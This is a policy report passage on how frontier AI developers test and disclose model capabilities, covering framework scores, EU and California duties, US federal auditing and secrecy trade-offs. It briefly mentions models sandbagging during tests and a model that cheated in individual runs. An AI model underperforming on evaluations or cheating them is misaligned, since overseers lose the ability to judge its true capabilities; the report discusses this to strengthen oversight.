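OpenAI has also used the opposite term, saying in an August 2026 update on two GPT-5.6 models that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The update places both models below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Maximum effort probably gives the best result among the settings OpenAI offers, but a model could still do better with a better scaffold.

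*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The policies were weak on analysing and evaluating risk, the area closest to capability testing, with a median score of 17%. A company that matched the strongest commitment among the twelve companies on every point would still have scored only 39% in this area, the lowest such figure of the study's four areas. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

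These scores compare policies with a demanding standard from older industries. They do not measure how well companies test their models, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. The study dates from 2025, and developers have revised their policies since. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. A developer can make such a change alone, whereas a party to a treaty needs the other party's consent to change its terms.

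### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria.

The code's chapter on safety and security also requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods to reduce the risk that a test understates what a model can do, including when the model sandbags. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could achieve, and the tools and scaffolds must match those expected in use. These duties cover most of the limits that lower a score, but "state of the art" changes quickly, so a regulator has to judge whether a particular prompt, scaffold or token budget was good enough.

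California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on what developers promise. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including how they apply to models used only inside the company, and sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A developer takes less legal risk by promising only "appropriate" testing than by promising a specific amount of elicitation, because failing to do the specific amount would clearly break the promise. SALT II had a similar weakness, because the country running a test could decide which flight data the other side needed.

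### Federal arrangements in the United States

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the federal government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether government testers get models without safeguards, how many tokens they can use or what result would delay a release.

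Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. They could still fill a gap, because seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero for commitments on internal audit.

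### What evaluators want published

Under the International Network's guide, testers should report their settings, including those they tried and rejected. For tests of agents, readers also need the token budget, the number of turns, the time limit and the cost per attempt.

Some current reports meet these requests better than others. AISI publishes its token caps, Anthropic disclosed the million-token limit on one of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's August update gives the reasoning effort used for its capability scores. But OpenAI did not publish its biology and chemistry thresholds when it released gpt-oss, and many benchmark scores still appear with no detail beyond the model's name.

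### Secrecy and restricted access

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full record of a biology or hacking test could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data or on websites that a model searches during the test. Developers also withhold commercial secrets, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed. Secrecy can also make it harder for users to probe a safeguard for weaknesses, which was part of Anthropic's reason for hiding the one in Claude Fable 5.

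Outside testers also need access that would be dangerous to give to everyone. For example, a stolen helpful-only model would be more useful to a criminal than the public version. Limiting such access to a few trusted testers is reasonable, but it means that other researchers cannot repeat the test and that the developer can influence who the testers are and what they publish.

These reasons apply much less to the basic limits on a test. Knowing that a developer stopped each attempt at a million tokens barely helps an attacker, but it can change how a reader interprets a failure. Disclosure can also warn people who need to prepare. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with safety and security researchers.

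Sensitive evidence can go to a regulator or auditor without becoming public. START required the two countries to share flight recordings, but it restricted who could receive the playback equipment and its technical documents. Under New START, inspectors could count a missile's re-entry vehicles without seeing their design. An AI developer could similarly publish its token limits, tools and number of attempts while showing the dangerous test questions only to approved outsiders. Those outsiders would also need to see the records of individual runs, because a list of settings would not reveal a broken tool, a hidden filter or a model that cheated.
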